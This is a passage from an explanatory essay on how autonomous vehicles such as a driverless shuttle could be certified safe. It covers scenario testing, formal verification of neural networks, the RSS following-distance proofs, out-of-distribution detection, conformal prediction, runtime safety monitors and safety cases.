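Testing every combination of parameters, which some engineers hope will avoid the choice of scenarios, requires a very large number of tests. For the cut-in, a grid with 100 values each for the two speeds, the gap and the sideways speed has 100 million points. Halving the distance between points multiplies that by about 16. That grid covers only four parameters, while Regulation 157 lists 20 for its three manoeuvres, including the slope of the road, the weather and the width of the other vehicle. Kusano and colleagues estimate that testing all possible appearances of objects could by itself make their set hundreds or thousands of times larger.

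Developers test representative cases rather than every possible one. If a vehicle pulls out of a driveway into the nearest lane, for example, it probably doesn't matter whether the road has two lanes in that direction or five. This reasoning is sound for braking distances, which change smoothly with speed, but less reliable for a neural network's response to an image, where a small change in appearance can matter. Waymo therefore tests separately whether its sensors and software recognise different kinds of road user, and relies on those results when it treats one pedestrian as representative of others.

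Random sampling does not have this problem. The figure of 299 is the same whether a situation has four parameters or 4,000, because it depends only on the required pass rate and confidence. However, it is hard to obtain a truly random sample of real use with all its parameters intact.

### Grounds for refusing approval

Failing a test scenario can be strong evidence even when passing it is not. If the shuttle hits a child-sized mannequin that a careful driver would have avoided, it does not avoid every preventable crash. The certifier can conclude this without knowing how common the situation is or what share of the shuttle's use the test scenarios represent.

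The failure does have to be genuine. A simulator may model the brakes incorrectly, and a model driver that brakes at the slightest drift may set an impossible standard. Before each launch, Waymo repeats about 70 of its scenarios on a track with the same software, and a certifier could do the same for any scenario where the operator disputes the failure. Even a genuine failure does not show that the shuttle would do more harm overall than human drivers, so it justifies refusal only if the safety threshold rules out serious defects as well as poor average performance.

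Waymo's trouble with school buses shows that a minimum list of test scenarios could be useful, depending on what it measures. A certifier could have required the software to stop, and stay stopped, for school buses with every common pattern of lights, which might have exposed the fault before release. Waymo's collision-avoidance tests were not designed to catch the fault, because their pass mark is based only on collisions and serious injuries.

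A fixed set of scenarios can therefore serve as a minimum requirement, which regulators add to whenever a new kind of failure appears. They can use it to keep a system off the road for failures that someone has already thought of. Before approving the shuttle, the certifier would also need a random sample of its real use, or other evidence about situations outside the set.

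## Can a mathematical proof replace testing?

A test shows what the shuttle does in one situation, while a mathematical proof can cover infinitely many. In formal verification, engineers write a specification, define a set of inputs, and prove that the system meets the specification for every input in the set, whether or not the training data contained it. If the certifier had such a proof for everything the shuttle could meet on its loop, nobody would need to inspect the supplier's recordings or drive three million kilometres. Engineers have proofs about neural networks and about driving, but neither kind covers everything on a street.

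### A network small enough to check by hand

Many neural networks repeat one simple operation thousands of times. ReLU, short for rectified linear unit, leaves a positive number unchanged and replaces a negative one with zero. Take a tiny network with two inputs, a and b, each between 0 and 1, and the output

y = ReLU(a − b) + ReLU(b − a).

Suppose the specification says that y never exceeds 1.5. Ten thousand random tests would find no violation, but they would not rule one out at an input nobody tried. A verification program might start by calculating interval bounds, which are the ranges that each value in the network can take:

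1. a − b lies between −1 and 1, so ReLU(a − b) lies between 0 and 1.
2. ReLU(b − a) also lies between 0 and 1, for the same reason.
3. y is therefore at most 2.

This is correct but too loose to prove the specification. It allows both terms to equal 1 at the same time, although the first needs a = 1 and b = 0 and the second needs a = 0 and b = 1. The program can fix this by splitting the inputs into two cases. If a is at least as large as b, the second term is zero and y = a − b. Otherwise, the first term is zero and y = b − a. Both differences are at most 1, so y never exceeds 1.

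Splitting gives exact answers, but the computation it needs grows quickly. Each ReLU is either active or zero, so a network with 300 of them has up to 2³⁰⁰ cases, or about 10⁹⁰. Practical programs therefore calculate bounds first and split only where the bounds are too loose.

### Proofs about collision warnings

An early success involved ACAS Xu, the version of the collision-avoidance system ACAS X for unmanned aircraft. Its engineers considered replacing a lookup table of more than two gigabytes with 45 small neural networks totaling less than three megabytes. Each network had 300 ReLUs and five inputs describing the distance, angles and speeds of the two aircraft. It scored five pieces of advice: "clear of conflict", or a weak or strong turn to the left or right. Engineers had tested the system in 1.5 million simulated encounters, but a fault could still lie between the points they tested.

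In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) checked ten properties of these networks. They showed that verifying even simple properties of such networks is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case. Their method lets some ReLUs temporarily have the wrong output and repairs them one at a time. It splits a ReLU into two cases only after repairing it five times. Splitting about a tenth of the ReLUs was often enough to settle the rest.

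| Property | Networks checked | Result |
|---|---|---|
| If the other aircraft is distant and much slower, the score for "clear of conflict" stays below a set limit | 45 | Proved for 41, no answer in time for 4 |
| Under similar conditions, "clear of conflict" never gets the worst score | 36 | Proved for 1, false for 35 |
| The network never advises "clear of conflict" in certain cases where the other aircraft is directly ahead | 42 | Proved for all |
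| If the aircraft are far apart in height, the network never advises a strong turn | 1 | No answer in time |
| If they are far apart in height and the last advice was "weak left", the network repeats it or advises "clear of conflict" | 1 | False |

The false result in the last row showed that the network differed from the lookup table, which the engineers would correct by retraining. The 35 failures in the second row turned out to be acceptable. The networks tend to repeat their previous advice even when the other aircraft is far away, so the specification was at fault.

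These proofs concern only the advice, and none of them shows that following it prevents collisions. Katz and colleagues left that to later work.

### Large networks, tiny sets of inputs

Verification programs have improved greatly since then. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports on a contest between 13 programs. The contest's main track had 24 benchmarks, up from 16 the year before (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*). The winner, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164 of the 3,373 problems (94%), proving the property in 1,982 and finding a counterexample in the other 1,182. The ACAS Xu properties, some of which originally took days to check, are now one of the benchmarks, with a limit of 116 seconds per problem. The largest network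 in the contest had 138 million parameters.

The sets of inputs have not grown in the same way. In most of the image recognition problems, the task is to determine whether small changes to the pixels of one image can change the network's answer. In one benchmark, an image has 3,072 colour values, and each may stay the same or move up or down by one step on a scale of 255. That allows up to 3³⁰⁷² different images, or about 10¹⁴⁶⁶, far more than anyone could test. But they all look the same to a person, and they would all count as one situation for the shuttle.

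Another benchmark allows the camera itself to move by distances such as a hundredth of a millimetre. At 30 km/h, the shuttle travels that far in about a millionth of a second.

A proof of this kind therefore covers only small changes to an image that somebody already had. It is useful against camera noise and deliberate tampering. But it does not cover a scene that nobody has photographed, such as two workers carrying a mirror across the road, so the certifier still has to ask what the collection of images leaves out.

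Networks that are easy to verify also tend to be less accurate. Ladner and colleagues include six image classifiers that researchers had trained to make such proofs possible. One of them classified 84% of the unaltered test images correctly, and a program could prove for 66% that changing each colour value by up to 2 steps would not affect the result. For a network trained to withstand changes of 8 steps, the figures were 57% and 35%. These are difficult research benchmarks, not driving systems, but the error rates are far higher than safety engineers want.

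Proofs can cover far more when a network has only a few inputs. Another benchmark in the contest contains small control networks with two to six inputs, and programs try to prove a safety property over the whole range of those inputs. The shuttle's engineers might do the same for a brake controller that receives only a distance and a speed. The proof would also depend on a mathematical description of how the vehicle responds.

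Researchers have tried to make proofs about camera images possible by generating the images from a few numbers. In one benchmark, a generative network produces an image of a vehicle ahead from the vehicle's distance and four numbers representing the surroundings. A second network estimates the distance from the image. The proof then covers every image the generator can produce within the stated ranges, which is a much more meaningful set than one image with altered pixels. But the generator was trained on recordings, so its images may omit whatever the recordings omit.

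A certifier also has to trust the verification program. Eight of the 13 programs in the contest gave at least one wrong answer or failed to supply a valid counterexample. The fourth-place program did so 94 times and the winner once. Rounding is another problem, because many verification methods assume exact arithmetic, while the computer in a vehicle rounds every result. Ladner and colleagues want future programs to produce proofs along with their answers, so that a separate, simpler program can check them.

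### Proving that a car will not hit the one in front

Although nobody can write a specification for pedestrians in terms of pixels, engineers can write one for distances and speeds. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017) of Mobileye, a company that develops driving systems, did this in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*. Their model, Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), turns five common-sense rules into mathematics: do not hit someone from behind, do not cut in recklessly, do not insist on right of way, be careful where visibility is limited, and avoid an accident if you can without causing another.

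Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) is meant to prove that a car will never cause an accident, provided that other road users stay within reasonable limits. The car could still be in an accident that it didn't cause. For example, a car with others on all sides can do nothing if one of them swerves into it.

The simplest case is one car following another. The front car may brake suddenly, and the rear car needs time to respond. If vᵣ and v_f are the speeds of the rear and front cars, the smallest safe gap is

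d = vᵣρ + ½aρ² + (vᵣ + aρ)²/2b − v_f²/2B.

Here ρ is the response time, a is the rear car's maximum acceleration during that time, b is its minimum deceleration when it then brakes, and B is the front car's maximum deceleration. The first two terms are the distance the rear car travels before it brakes. The third is its braking distance, and the last is the front car's. If the result is negative, the safe gap is zero.

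Suppose both cars are travelling at 20 m/s (72 km/h), the response time is 0.5 seconds, and the rear car accelerates at no more than 2 m/s² before braking at 4 m/s² or more. The front car brakes at no more than 8 m/s². Then d = 10 + 0.25 + 55.125 − 25, or about 40.4 m.

The formula leads to a proof for a journey of any length:

1. While the gap is larger than d, the cars are not touching.
2. If the gap falls below d, the rear car must respond within ρ seconds and then brake at b or harder.
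3. By the formula, either the gap becomes safe again or the rear car stops before it reaches the front one.
4. A car that has stopped may not start again until the gap is safe, so the argument returns to the first step.

*Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) describes how other researchers confirmed this reasoning with a theorem prover, a program that checks each step of a proof. They showed that the rules prevent collisions along the direction of travel.

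Hasuo (2022), in *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety*, points out that RSS is more about breaking safety down into conditions that engineers can check than about how to drive. The rules apply however the driving software works, so a short conventional program could check each manoeuvre that a learned planner proposed and reject any that broke them. The certifier would not need to know what the planner's training data contained, and could treat this program as the kind of simple safety subsystem that justifies confidence before road testing.

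### What the following-distance proof assumes

The table changes one assumption at a time in the example above.

| Change | Safe gap |
|---|---|
| None | 40.4 m |
| The front car is travelling at 18 m/s, not 20 | 45.1 m |
| The front car brakes at 10 m/s² | 45.4 m |
| The rear car takes 1 second to respond | 56.5 m |
| The rear car brakes at only 3 m/s² | 58.8 m |
| The front car stops instantly | 65.4 m |

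The proof is valid but does not cover these changes, so a car that keeps a gap of 40.4 m may crash under any of them. For example, if the front car brakes at 10 m/s², the rear car hits it at about 23 km/h.

Safer values require cars to leave more space on the road. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues explain that a very large value of B makes the model cover more cases but leads to extremely defensive driving. At the extreme, a car must treat every moving vehicle ahead as if it were standing still, which would disrupt normal traffic. The researchers want regulators to choose the values, because they determine what drivers may assume about one another.

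Perception is a bigger problem, because the formula requires the gap and both speeds, which the shuttle must estimate from sensor data. If it overestimates the front car's speed by 2 m/s, it will follow nearly 5 m too closely. If the camera network misses a pedestrian, the program has no distance to check.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues treat perception separately, using statistics. They reject road testing as a way to prove that fatal errors occur less than once in a billion hours, because it would take about 30 billion miles. Instead, they propose detecting each object with at least two independent sensing systems, and say that about 100,000 hours of recorded driving would be enough to validate them.

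The saving depends on the two systems failing independently. Suppose each fails during one hour in 32,000. If their failures are independent, both will fail during the same hour about once in a billion hours, and 95,000 hours without a failure would be enough to support the claimed failure rate for each system. But if just 1% of one system's failures come from objects that also make the other fail, they will fail together about once in three million hours, more than 300 times as often. Littlewood and Strigini's explanation of why separately written programs fail together applies here too, since some objects are hard for every sensor.

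A proof also covers only what is in its specification. None of the five rules, for example, requires a car to wait while a school bus has its stop arm out.

### Guaranteed safe AI

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, propose a similar approach for AI systems in general. Their 17 authors include the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, as well as Clark Barrett, who worked on Reluplex. A guaranteed safe system, on their definition, needs three components:

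- A world model describes mathematically how the system affects its surroundings, including what is uncertain. For the shuttle, it might describe how the brakes respond in rain and how fast people can run.
- A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. It might require the probability of injuring someone to stay below one in ten million per trip.
- A verifier provides a proof, or a bound on a probability, to show that the system meets the specification in the world model.

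Dalrymple and colleagues consider tests alone inadequate for the most dangerous systems. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months before releasing it, yet users bypassed its safety measures within a day. An attacker may also be better than the testers at finding dangerous inputs. Dalrymple and colleagues compare AI with civil engineering, where about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade. Better theory has since cut the collapse rate to less than 0.4% per decade.

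They accept that testing can support modest claims. They write that if a car drives a million miles without intervention, its failure rate in the same conditions is probably below one in a million miles. The zero-failure formula gives only 63% confidence in that claim. They also warn that the conditions may change, for instance if people drive more aggressively around autonomous cars once they are used to them.

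The world model should cover every future effect that matters for safety and, where feasible, include more possibilities than reality does. This over-approximation is the best way formal methods have to handle unknown training coverage. If the model allows any solid object to appear anywhere the sensors cannot see, nobody has to list sofas, parade floats and dinosaur costumes. However, the shuttle has to drive more slowly. With a response time of half a second and braking of 4 m/s², it would have to stay below about 12 km/h to be able to stop for someone who steps out from between parked cars 3 m ahead.

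### Does the world model bring the unknown back?

Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintained a widely used program for software testing, objects in his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* that "you haven't actually solved the problem, you've just moved it around a bit". Someone still has to show that the world model matches the world closely enough, and the model can omit situations just as the training data can. If the shuttle's engineers assume that its sensors detect every solid object, and the sensors fail to detect a large mirror, the proof will hold in the model but not on the street.

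This move still has some value, because a reviewer who reads the assumption that sensors detect all solid objects might think of mirrors as an exception. Nobody can tell from a network's parameters that its training data contained no mirrors. The advantage shrinks if the world model is also a large network trained on recordings.

Dickson (2024) argues in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* that physics, chemistry and biology have no complete set of symbolic rules from which to derive proofs of safety. Even with such rules, it would be hard for software to get accurate enough data about the world. Hatfield-Dodds discusses a proposal that DNA synthesis machines should have to prove a sequence is harmless to people before making it. He thinks this would take something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology. An autonomous shuttle is a much easier case, because engineers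 understand brakes and the speed of pedestrians far better than the effects of an unfamiliar piece of DNA on the body.

Hatfield-Dodds also considers it impossible to reason about the parameters of modern AI models, since even a small model with a few billion parameters is far too large for existing tools. The 2026 competition is consistent with his view, since its largest network was many times smaller and the problems for that network concerned changes to the pixels of particular images. He still wants formal verification to be one method among several.

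Dickson understood supporters to be promising proofs of a 0% failure rate. Martinez Suñe replied in an online discussion that the approach does not depend on this, because a specification can allow a certain probability of harm. However, a probability calculated in a world model is only as accurate as the model.

*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, a post by one of the proposal's co-authors, names Dickson and Hatfield-Dodds as the proposal's two most substantial critics. The post did not settle the debate, and one commenter on it called it "risible" to claim that anyone could build a model broad enough to be certain to contain reality yet narrow enough to be useful. The same commenter liked monitoring systems in use, but said it would be pointless if people really had a guarantee. Monitoring would still be useful with a conditional guarantee, because such a guarantee is useful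 only while its conditions hold, and monitors can help to check them.

A commenter on the post also asks how anyone could over-approximate human psychology. This problem would matter more for a system that talks to people than for the shuttle. The human body limits how fast a pedestrian can move, but there is no comparable limit on what a person might be persuaded to do.

Recent progress has been clearest in the verifier. Vibecheck, the runner-up in the 2026 competition, solved 3,108 problems without a recorded wrong answer. Its developers built it in two months with an AI coding assistant, which suggests that AI may make verification programs much cheaper to build. That would help supporters of guaranteed safe AI, but it would not make the world model more accurate.

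The competition's new specification format can also describe properties that involve several networks at once. In principle, the shuttle's operator could use this to prove that an updated network gives nearly the same outputs as the old one for every input in a stated set. Such a proof would be valuable evidence that the update had made nothing worse, but only for those inputs.

### Proving a bound on residual risk

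He, Fan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Towards provable probabilistic safety for scalable embodied AI systems* that engineers should try to prove that a complex machine's residual risk is below a threshold, instead of trying to prove that it is safe in every scenario. They calculate this risk as Σ P(x) × I(x), where P(x) is the probability of scenario x and I(x) is 1 if the machine fails in it and 0 otherwise. Importance sampling estimates the same sum.

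A full proof of safety requires I(x) = 0 for every scenario, while the weaker proof requires only that the sum stay below the threshold. If the shuttle failed only when workers carried a mirror across the road, and this happened on one trip in a billion, it would not meet the first requirement but would meet the second with a threshold of one in ten million.

Engineers could first prove a loose bound, then improve the machine and prove a tighter one. He and colleagues give example thresholds ranging from one failure per 10,000 items for robots that handle objects to one per billion flight hours for aircraft.

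They would treat two kinds of uncertainty differently. The shuttle does not affect the weather, so engineers can use data on how often each kind of weather naturally occurs. People may react to the shuttle, or even try to make it fail, so engineers should assume the worst behaviour that is reasonably possible. This is more cautious than a simulation in which everyone behaves as they did in the recordings.

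He and colleagues consider their approach as reliable as a full proof and almost as practical as simulation. It is as reliable as a proof only if P describes the real street, and importance sampling has the same limitation. Using a random sample of real trips would remove the need to model P, but would require as many miles as a road test.

Combining a proof with road tests could reduce the distance the shuttle has to drive. Suppose engineers have proved that it injures nobody as long as a list of assumptions holds. Then

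P(injury) = P(an assumption fails) × P(injury if one fails).

The proof's assumptions can fail much more often than people get hurt, so their failure rate takes less driving to measure. If the shuttle drove 30,000 km without a failed assumption, the operator could claim with 95% confidence that there is fewer than one failure per 10,000 km. If the operator then staged 299 randomly chosen failures on a track and none injured a mannequin, it could claim with the same confidence that no more than 1% of failures lead to injury. Together, these results would support a rate below one injury per million kilometres. The confidence in that rate would be at least 90%, because each test has up to a 5% chance of misleading. One shuttle could do the driving in 200 days, while measuring the injury rate directly would take it 55 years.

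This works only if the operator notices every failed assumption. It is easy to record that a car ahead braked at 10 m/s², but not that the cameras missed a pedestrian. Finding such cases requires a second set of sensors or people who review the recordings, and either may miss a failure if nobody wrote down the assumption behind it. The 299 staged failures would also have to be a random sample of the ways the assumptions fail on the road.

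## Can the system detect what it was not trained for?

Proofs and road tests would be easier to rely on if the shuttle could recognise input unlike its training data and respond safely by slowing down, stopping or requesting human help. Engineers call this recognition out-of-distribution detection. With a reliable detector, the certifier would not need a list of everything the training data left out. For example, the shuttle could respond safely to a parade float without identifying it, as long as it detected that its training data contained nothing similar.

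### How detectors work

Most detectors give each input a score and raise an alarm when the score crosses a threshold. The simplest scores measure confidence. A network that sorts objects into classes gives each class a number, called a logit, and a standard formula turns the logits into probabilities that add up to 100%. The detector raises an alarm if the highest logit or probability is low. This takes almost no extra computing, but networks are often confident when they are wrong. A network whose only classes are "road", "car" and "person" has to divide the full 100% among them even when the image shows a sofa.

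Other detectors measure how far an input is from the training data by comparing the network's features, the numbers it computes internally to describe an input, with those of training examples. One is PixOOD, which *Towards Real-Time PixOOD* (de Martino, Aromolo and colleagues, 2026) adapts for vehicle computers. PixOOD divides an image into small patches and stores 1,000 typical patches for each of 19 classes. It flags any patch that does not plausibly fit any of these classes.

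A third approach is to train several networks on the same data from different random starting points and check where their outputs disagree. The networks tend to agree on inputs like their training examples and may disagree on others, because the data did not constrain their outputs there. However, they may also share a mistake, since they all learned from the same recordings.

### Unfamiliar inputs and wrong answers

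A system can handle unfamiliar inputs correctly and still make errors on familiar ones. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) gives the example of a traffic-sign reader built for Europe. A Chinese sign is outside its operating domain. A rare European sign is inside the domain, but the training images may contain too few examples of it. The network may also have failed to learn a sign because of how engineers trained it, and a detector that looks for unfamiliar inputs is unlikely to flag that sign.

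In *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026) recommend separate monitors for the operating domain, unfamiliar input and the network's own errors. Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) found in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* that very good scores for detecting unfamiliar input can give a false impression of safety. The scores also did not show which monitor was best at catching errors.

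Monitoring the operating domain is the simplest of these tasks. In *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis*, Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance (2025) designed a monitor for a self-parking car. They analysed what could cause a collision, listed measurable conditions such as fog, rain and light, and built a model that continually estimates how likely the car's object detector is to work. The shuttle could use a similar monitor to stop in thick fog, but the monitor would cover only the conditions somebody had listed.

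### What conformal prediction guarantees

Conformal prediction adds a guarantee to a network's answers. The National Academies' example of label sets that contain the true label with probability 0.99 relies on this method, which works as follows:

1. Engineers collect 999 labelled images that the network did not train on, called calibration data.
2. They give each image an error score, which is 1 minus the probability that the network assigned to the true label.
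3. They sort the scores and use the 990th smallest as a cutoff.
4. For a new image, the method outputs every label whose error score is no higher than the cutoff.

If the new image comes from the same source as the other 999, the score of its true label is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the combined ranking. There is therefore a 99% chance that it is among the lowest 990, and if it is, the output list of labels includes the true one. This holds for any network, though a bad one will produce longer lists. The shuttle could slow down whenever a list contained both "shadow" and "pedestrian".

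The guarantee holds only if the new image and the calibration images are exchangeable, meaning that all orderings of the 1,000 images were equally likely. If engineers calibrate in July and the shuttle runs in December, the 99% is no longer guaranteed. The guarantee also fails for a sofa if "sofa" is not one of the labels, because no list can then contain the true label.

Even with suitable data, the 99% is an average over all images. If 2% of the images were taken at night, the method could be right for every daytime image and only half of the night images, and still reach 99%. Guaranteeing a much lower error rate also requires much more data. For an error rate of α, engineers need at least 1/α − 1 calibration images. With fewer, the method has to output every label to keep its guarantee. An error rate of one in 100 million would therefore take about 100 million images, which would have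 to come from separate encounters, not consecutive video frames.

Engineers can also use the method to raise an alarm when a new image's unfamiliarity score exceeds the 990th-lowest score among the calibration images. This limits false alarms to 1% of familiar images, but it doesn't guarantee that the alarm will catch any particular share of unfamiliar images, because the calibration data contain none.

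### When detection cannot be learned

Fang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?*, investigated whether an algorithm could learn to detect all kinds of unfamiliar input from familiar examples alone. Let R_in be a detector's error rate on familiar inputs and R_out its error rate on unfamiliar ones. If a share α of all inputs is unfamiliar, the overall error rate is

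R = (1 − α)R_in + αR_out.

The training examples contain no information about α or the unfamiliar inputs. Fang and colleagues prove that learning is possible only if, for every α, the lowest achievable R equals (1 − α) times the lowest achievable R_in plus α times the lowest achievable R_out. In effect, the same detector must be able to do as well as possible on both familiar and unfamiliar inputs.

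A system may be unable to detect unfamiliar inputs when they overlap with familiar ones. Suppose two workers carry a large mirror across the road, and it reflects only more road, so that the camera image is identical to one of an empty street. A detector that uses only the image must give both scenes the same answer, so it will either miss the mirror or raise a false alarm on the empty street. A second sensor would help only if it responded differently to the mirror than to an empty street.

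Fang and colleagues also prove that detection can be unlearnable even without any overlap. For the standard type of network they study, with no further restriction on the data, detection is learnable only if the number of possible inputs is finite. A digital camera can produce only a finite number of images, but far too many for this to help in practice. *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2024), an extended version of the paper, proves similar results for a measure that does not depend on the alarm threshold, so choosing a better threshold would not solve the problem.

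These results leave room for a detector that works under stated assumptions, though they rule out one that works in all circumstances. *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (Garov and Chaudhuri, 2025) shows that detection becomes learnable if every unfamiliar input is more than some known distance τ from every familiar one. The paper's procedure in effect accepts an input only if it is within τ of a training example. It therefore never accepts an unfamiliar input, and its false alarms become rarer as the number of training examples grows.

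Those false alarms occur when a familiar kind of input is far from every example collected so far, so their rate is a form of missing mass. Under this assumption, gaps in the data cause unnecessary stops instead of crashes, which is a great improvement. But whether the assumption holds depends on how engineers measure distance. If the network gives nearly the same features to Koopman's two stop-sign scenes, the leaning pedestrian and the construction worker, a distance-based detector will not separate them.

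### Error rates on driving data

Researchers often set a detector's threshold so that it catches 95% of the anomalous pixels or laser points in a test, and then report what share of the ordinary ones it wrongly flags.

*Neural Distribution Prior for LiDAR Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Li, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) tested detectors for lidar, which measures distances with laser pulses. It used recordings from *Spotting the Unexpected (STU)* (2025), a dataset of road anomalies such as buckets, chairs and surfboards. De Martino and colleagues tested versions of PixOOD on 1,203 camera images of roads with small obstacles and 1,800 railway images with artificial obstacles.

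| Detector | Test | Ordinary pixels or points wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence (highest logit) | Lidar, road | 81% |
| Disagreement among networks | Lidar, road | 58% |
| Li and colleagues' best method | Lidar, road | 3.3% |
| PixOOD | Camera, road area only | 1.8% |
| PixOOD | Camera, whole image | 70% |
| PixOOD, best result | Railway camera, whole image | 30% |

The usual camera test ignores everything outside the road area, such as buildings and trees. De Martino and colleagues call this test optimistic, because a detector in use has to process the whole image. The shuttle could ignore alarms away from the road, but it would first need to know where the road is. Li and colleagues show an ordinary lidar network getting this wrong by labelling an armchair as part of the road.

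Li and colleagues' own method learns partly from artificial anomalies, made by raising patches of road into random lumps. This works well for buckets and chairs, but it may not prepare a detector for a pothole. The method also does much worse on whole objects than on single points. They report an object recognition score of 31 out of 100 on the final test, compared with 52 on the data they used during development. The score falls with every missed object and every false detection. It may understate how often a car would notice something, because an object with a badly drawn outline counts as missed.

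Detectors are improving quickly. *LARAD* (2026) reports that on one camera benchmark, a 2022 method wrongly flagged 41% of ordinary pixels, a 2023 method 12%, and its own method 2.5%. But when Li and colleagues applied the 2023 method to lidar, it flagged every ordinary point. This fits Fang and colleagues' conclusion that nobody should expect one detector to work everywhere.

### A checker that can overrule the driver

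A simple safety monitor, such as the shuttle's radar-triggered brake, does not need to measure unfamiliarity. It overrules the learned controller, the program that drives, whenever a collision is imminent. If the monitor prevents a share c of the accidents that the controller would otherwise cause, then

accident rate = controller's accident rate × (1 − c).

Terrosi, Strigini and Bondavalli (2022) argue in *Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors* that c depends on which mistakes the controller makes. They therefore call it an illusory solution to measure c once and then retrain the controller as often as engineers like.

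A safety monitor can prevent a smaller share of crashes as the controller it protects improves. In one driving-simulator study, researchers saved a learned controller at five stages of training and ran each version through 2,400 trips. They then replayed the crashes with a lidar-based monitor that could brake during the last two seconds. In normal traffic without the monitor, the last version had 42% fewer crashes per kilometre than the second. But the monitor prevented only 57% of the last version's crashes, compared with 76% of the second's, because more of them were of kinds it could not handle.

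With twice as many other vehicles, improving the controller made the car as a whole more dangerous. The controller alone went from 0.69 to 0.51 crashes per kilometre, but the controller with the monitor went from 0.17 to 0.20.

These were very poor drivers, and Terrosi and colleagues do not claim the effect is common in real cars. Their experiment shows that it can happen, so a certifier cannot assume a monitor will work as well after an update. They conclude that engineers need to test the controller and monitor together after every change.

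### How often may the detector and fallback fail?

Suppose a fleet, like Koopman's imaginary fleets, meets one dangerous surprise per million miles, or 100 in 100 million miles. Suppose also that each surprise the system fails to handle kills one person, and that the fleet causes no other deaths. To match the average driver's rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, the detector and the fallback together can fail in only about 1.1% of surprises.

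If the detector catches 99% of surprises and the fallback succeeds in 99% of those cases, the combined system fails in 1 − 0.99², or 1.99%, of surprises, nearly twice the limit. At 99.5% each, it would just meet the limit. A detector that caught only 95% of surprises would allow five deaths even if the fallback always worked. However, the 95% in the tests above refers to pixels or points, and a car may detect an object from only some of its pixels.

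To show a failure rate below 1.09% at 95% confidence, the system must handle about 273 surprises without a failure (ln(0.05)/ln(0.9891), by the zero-failure formula). The fleet would have to drive about 273 million miles to encounter that many. The table gives the same calculation for other rates of surprise.

| Dangerous surprises | Failures allowed | Surprises needed without a failure | Miles to meet them |
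|---|---|---|---|
| One per 100,000 miles | 0.11% | 2,747 | 275 million |
| One per million miles | 1.1% | 273 | 273 million |
| One per 10 million miles | 10.9% | 26 | 260 million |

The required test distance hardly depends on how rare surprises are, because rarer surprises allow a higher failure rate but take longer to encounter. The distance is also almost the same as the 275 million miles needed to test the death rate directly, so adding a detector does not shorten the road test, though it may make the fleet much safer.

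Engineers could avoid nearly all of that driving by staging 273 surprises on a track, if these were a random sample of the surprises in real use. Nobody can invent such a sample, because it would have to include surprises that nobody has thought of.

The best substitutes may be singletons, the kinds of event that appear only once in a large driving log. By Good–Turing reasoning, a randomly chosen singleton should be fairly typical of the next new kind of event. Engineers could remove 273 dangerous singletons from the training data, retrain the network, and test in simulation whether the detector and fallback handle them. Collecting that many would still take at least 273 million miles of driving, though ordinary cars could record them, as with recorded cut-ins. The test would not cover dangers that never entered the log.

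### False alarms

A more sensitive detector misses fewer surprises but raises more false alarms. De Martino and colleagues aim to process at least 25 images a second, which is 3,600 images per mile at 25 mph. If the detector wrongly stopped the car for one image in a million, that would happen about every 278 miles, or 3,600 times for every real surprise in the example above.

Needless stops can hurt people too. Terrosi and colleagues note that some test vehicles are often hit from behind after braking hard. At this rate, a fleet would make 360,000 needless stops in 100 million miles. If one in 330,000 of these stops killed somebody, false alarms alone would reach the allowance of 1.09 deaths.

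Engineers can reduce the problem by waiting until several images in a row trigger the alarm, or by slowing down before stopping. Waiting for five images takes 0.2 seconds, during which a car at 25 mph travels just over two metres.

False alarms are at least easy to measure. Engineers can run the detector in what *CUBICS* calls shadow mode, recording its outputs without letting the vehicle act on them. A few thousand miles would be enough to measure a rate of one false alarm every 278 miles, but would probably include no dangerous surprises.

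### When stopping is not safe

The fallback also has to work in situations missing from the training data. Stopping is dangerous in a fast lane or in front of an ambulance, as Waymo's stalled cars showed during San Francisco's power failure. To pull over instead, the car has to recognise a safe place to do so. Detecting a hazard doesn't help if the car then responds wrongly, as with the Waymo car that drove into the flood in San Antonio.

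A remote assistant can help once the vehicle has stopped, but usually not in an emergency. At 30 km/h, the shuttle travels 83 metres in the ten seconds an assistant might need to look at the video and answer. Assistants also make mistakes, as one did about the school bus in Austin. If every surprise went to an assistant and one answer in 100 were dangerously wrong, human error would use up nearly all of the 1.1%. Assistants would also struggle to stay attentive if they received thousands of false alarms for each real surprise.

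Some unexpected events affect many cars at once. Suppose 3,000 robotaxis each need two minutes of remote help a day. On average, about four need help at any moment, so ten assistants should normally be enough. But if a power failure makes 300 cars ask for help together, the ten assistants will take an hour to deal with them all, provided the mobile network still works. A certifier should therefore test what the vehicle does when nobody answers.

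## What do regulators certify instead of a benchmark score?

Regulators increasingly require the maker to write a safety case, a structured argument that the system is safe enough, which an official then accepts or rejects. The safety case combines road tests, simulations and proofs, because each leaves questions that the others may answer. Waymo uses this kind of argument before releasing its cars. In June 2026 a United Nations forum adopted the first worldwide rules for driverless vehicles, which rely on safety cases.

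### A short safety case for the shuttle

A safety case consists of claims, evidence, arguments and defeaters. A claim is a statement the maker wants the certifier to accept. Evidence is something the certifier can inspect, such as a test log, and an argument is the reasoning for why the evidence supports the claim. A defeater is a specific reason to doubt any of these. The maker has to answer each defeater, narrow the claim, or admit that some doubt remains.

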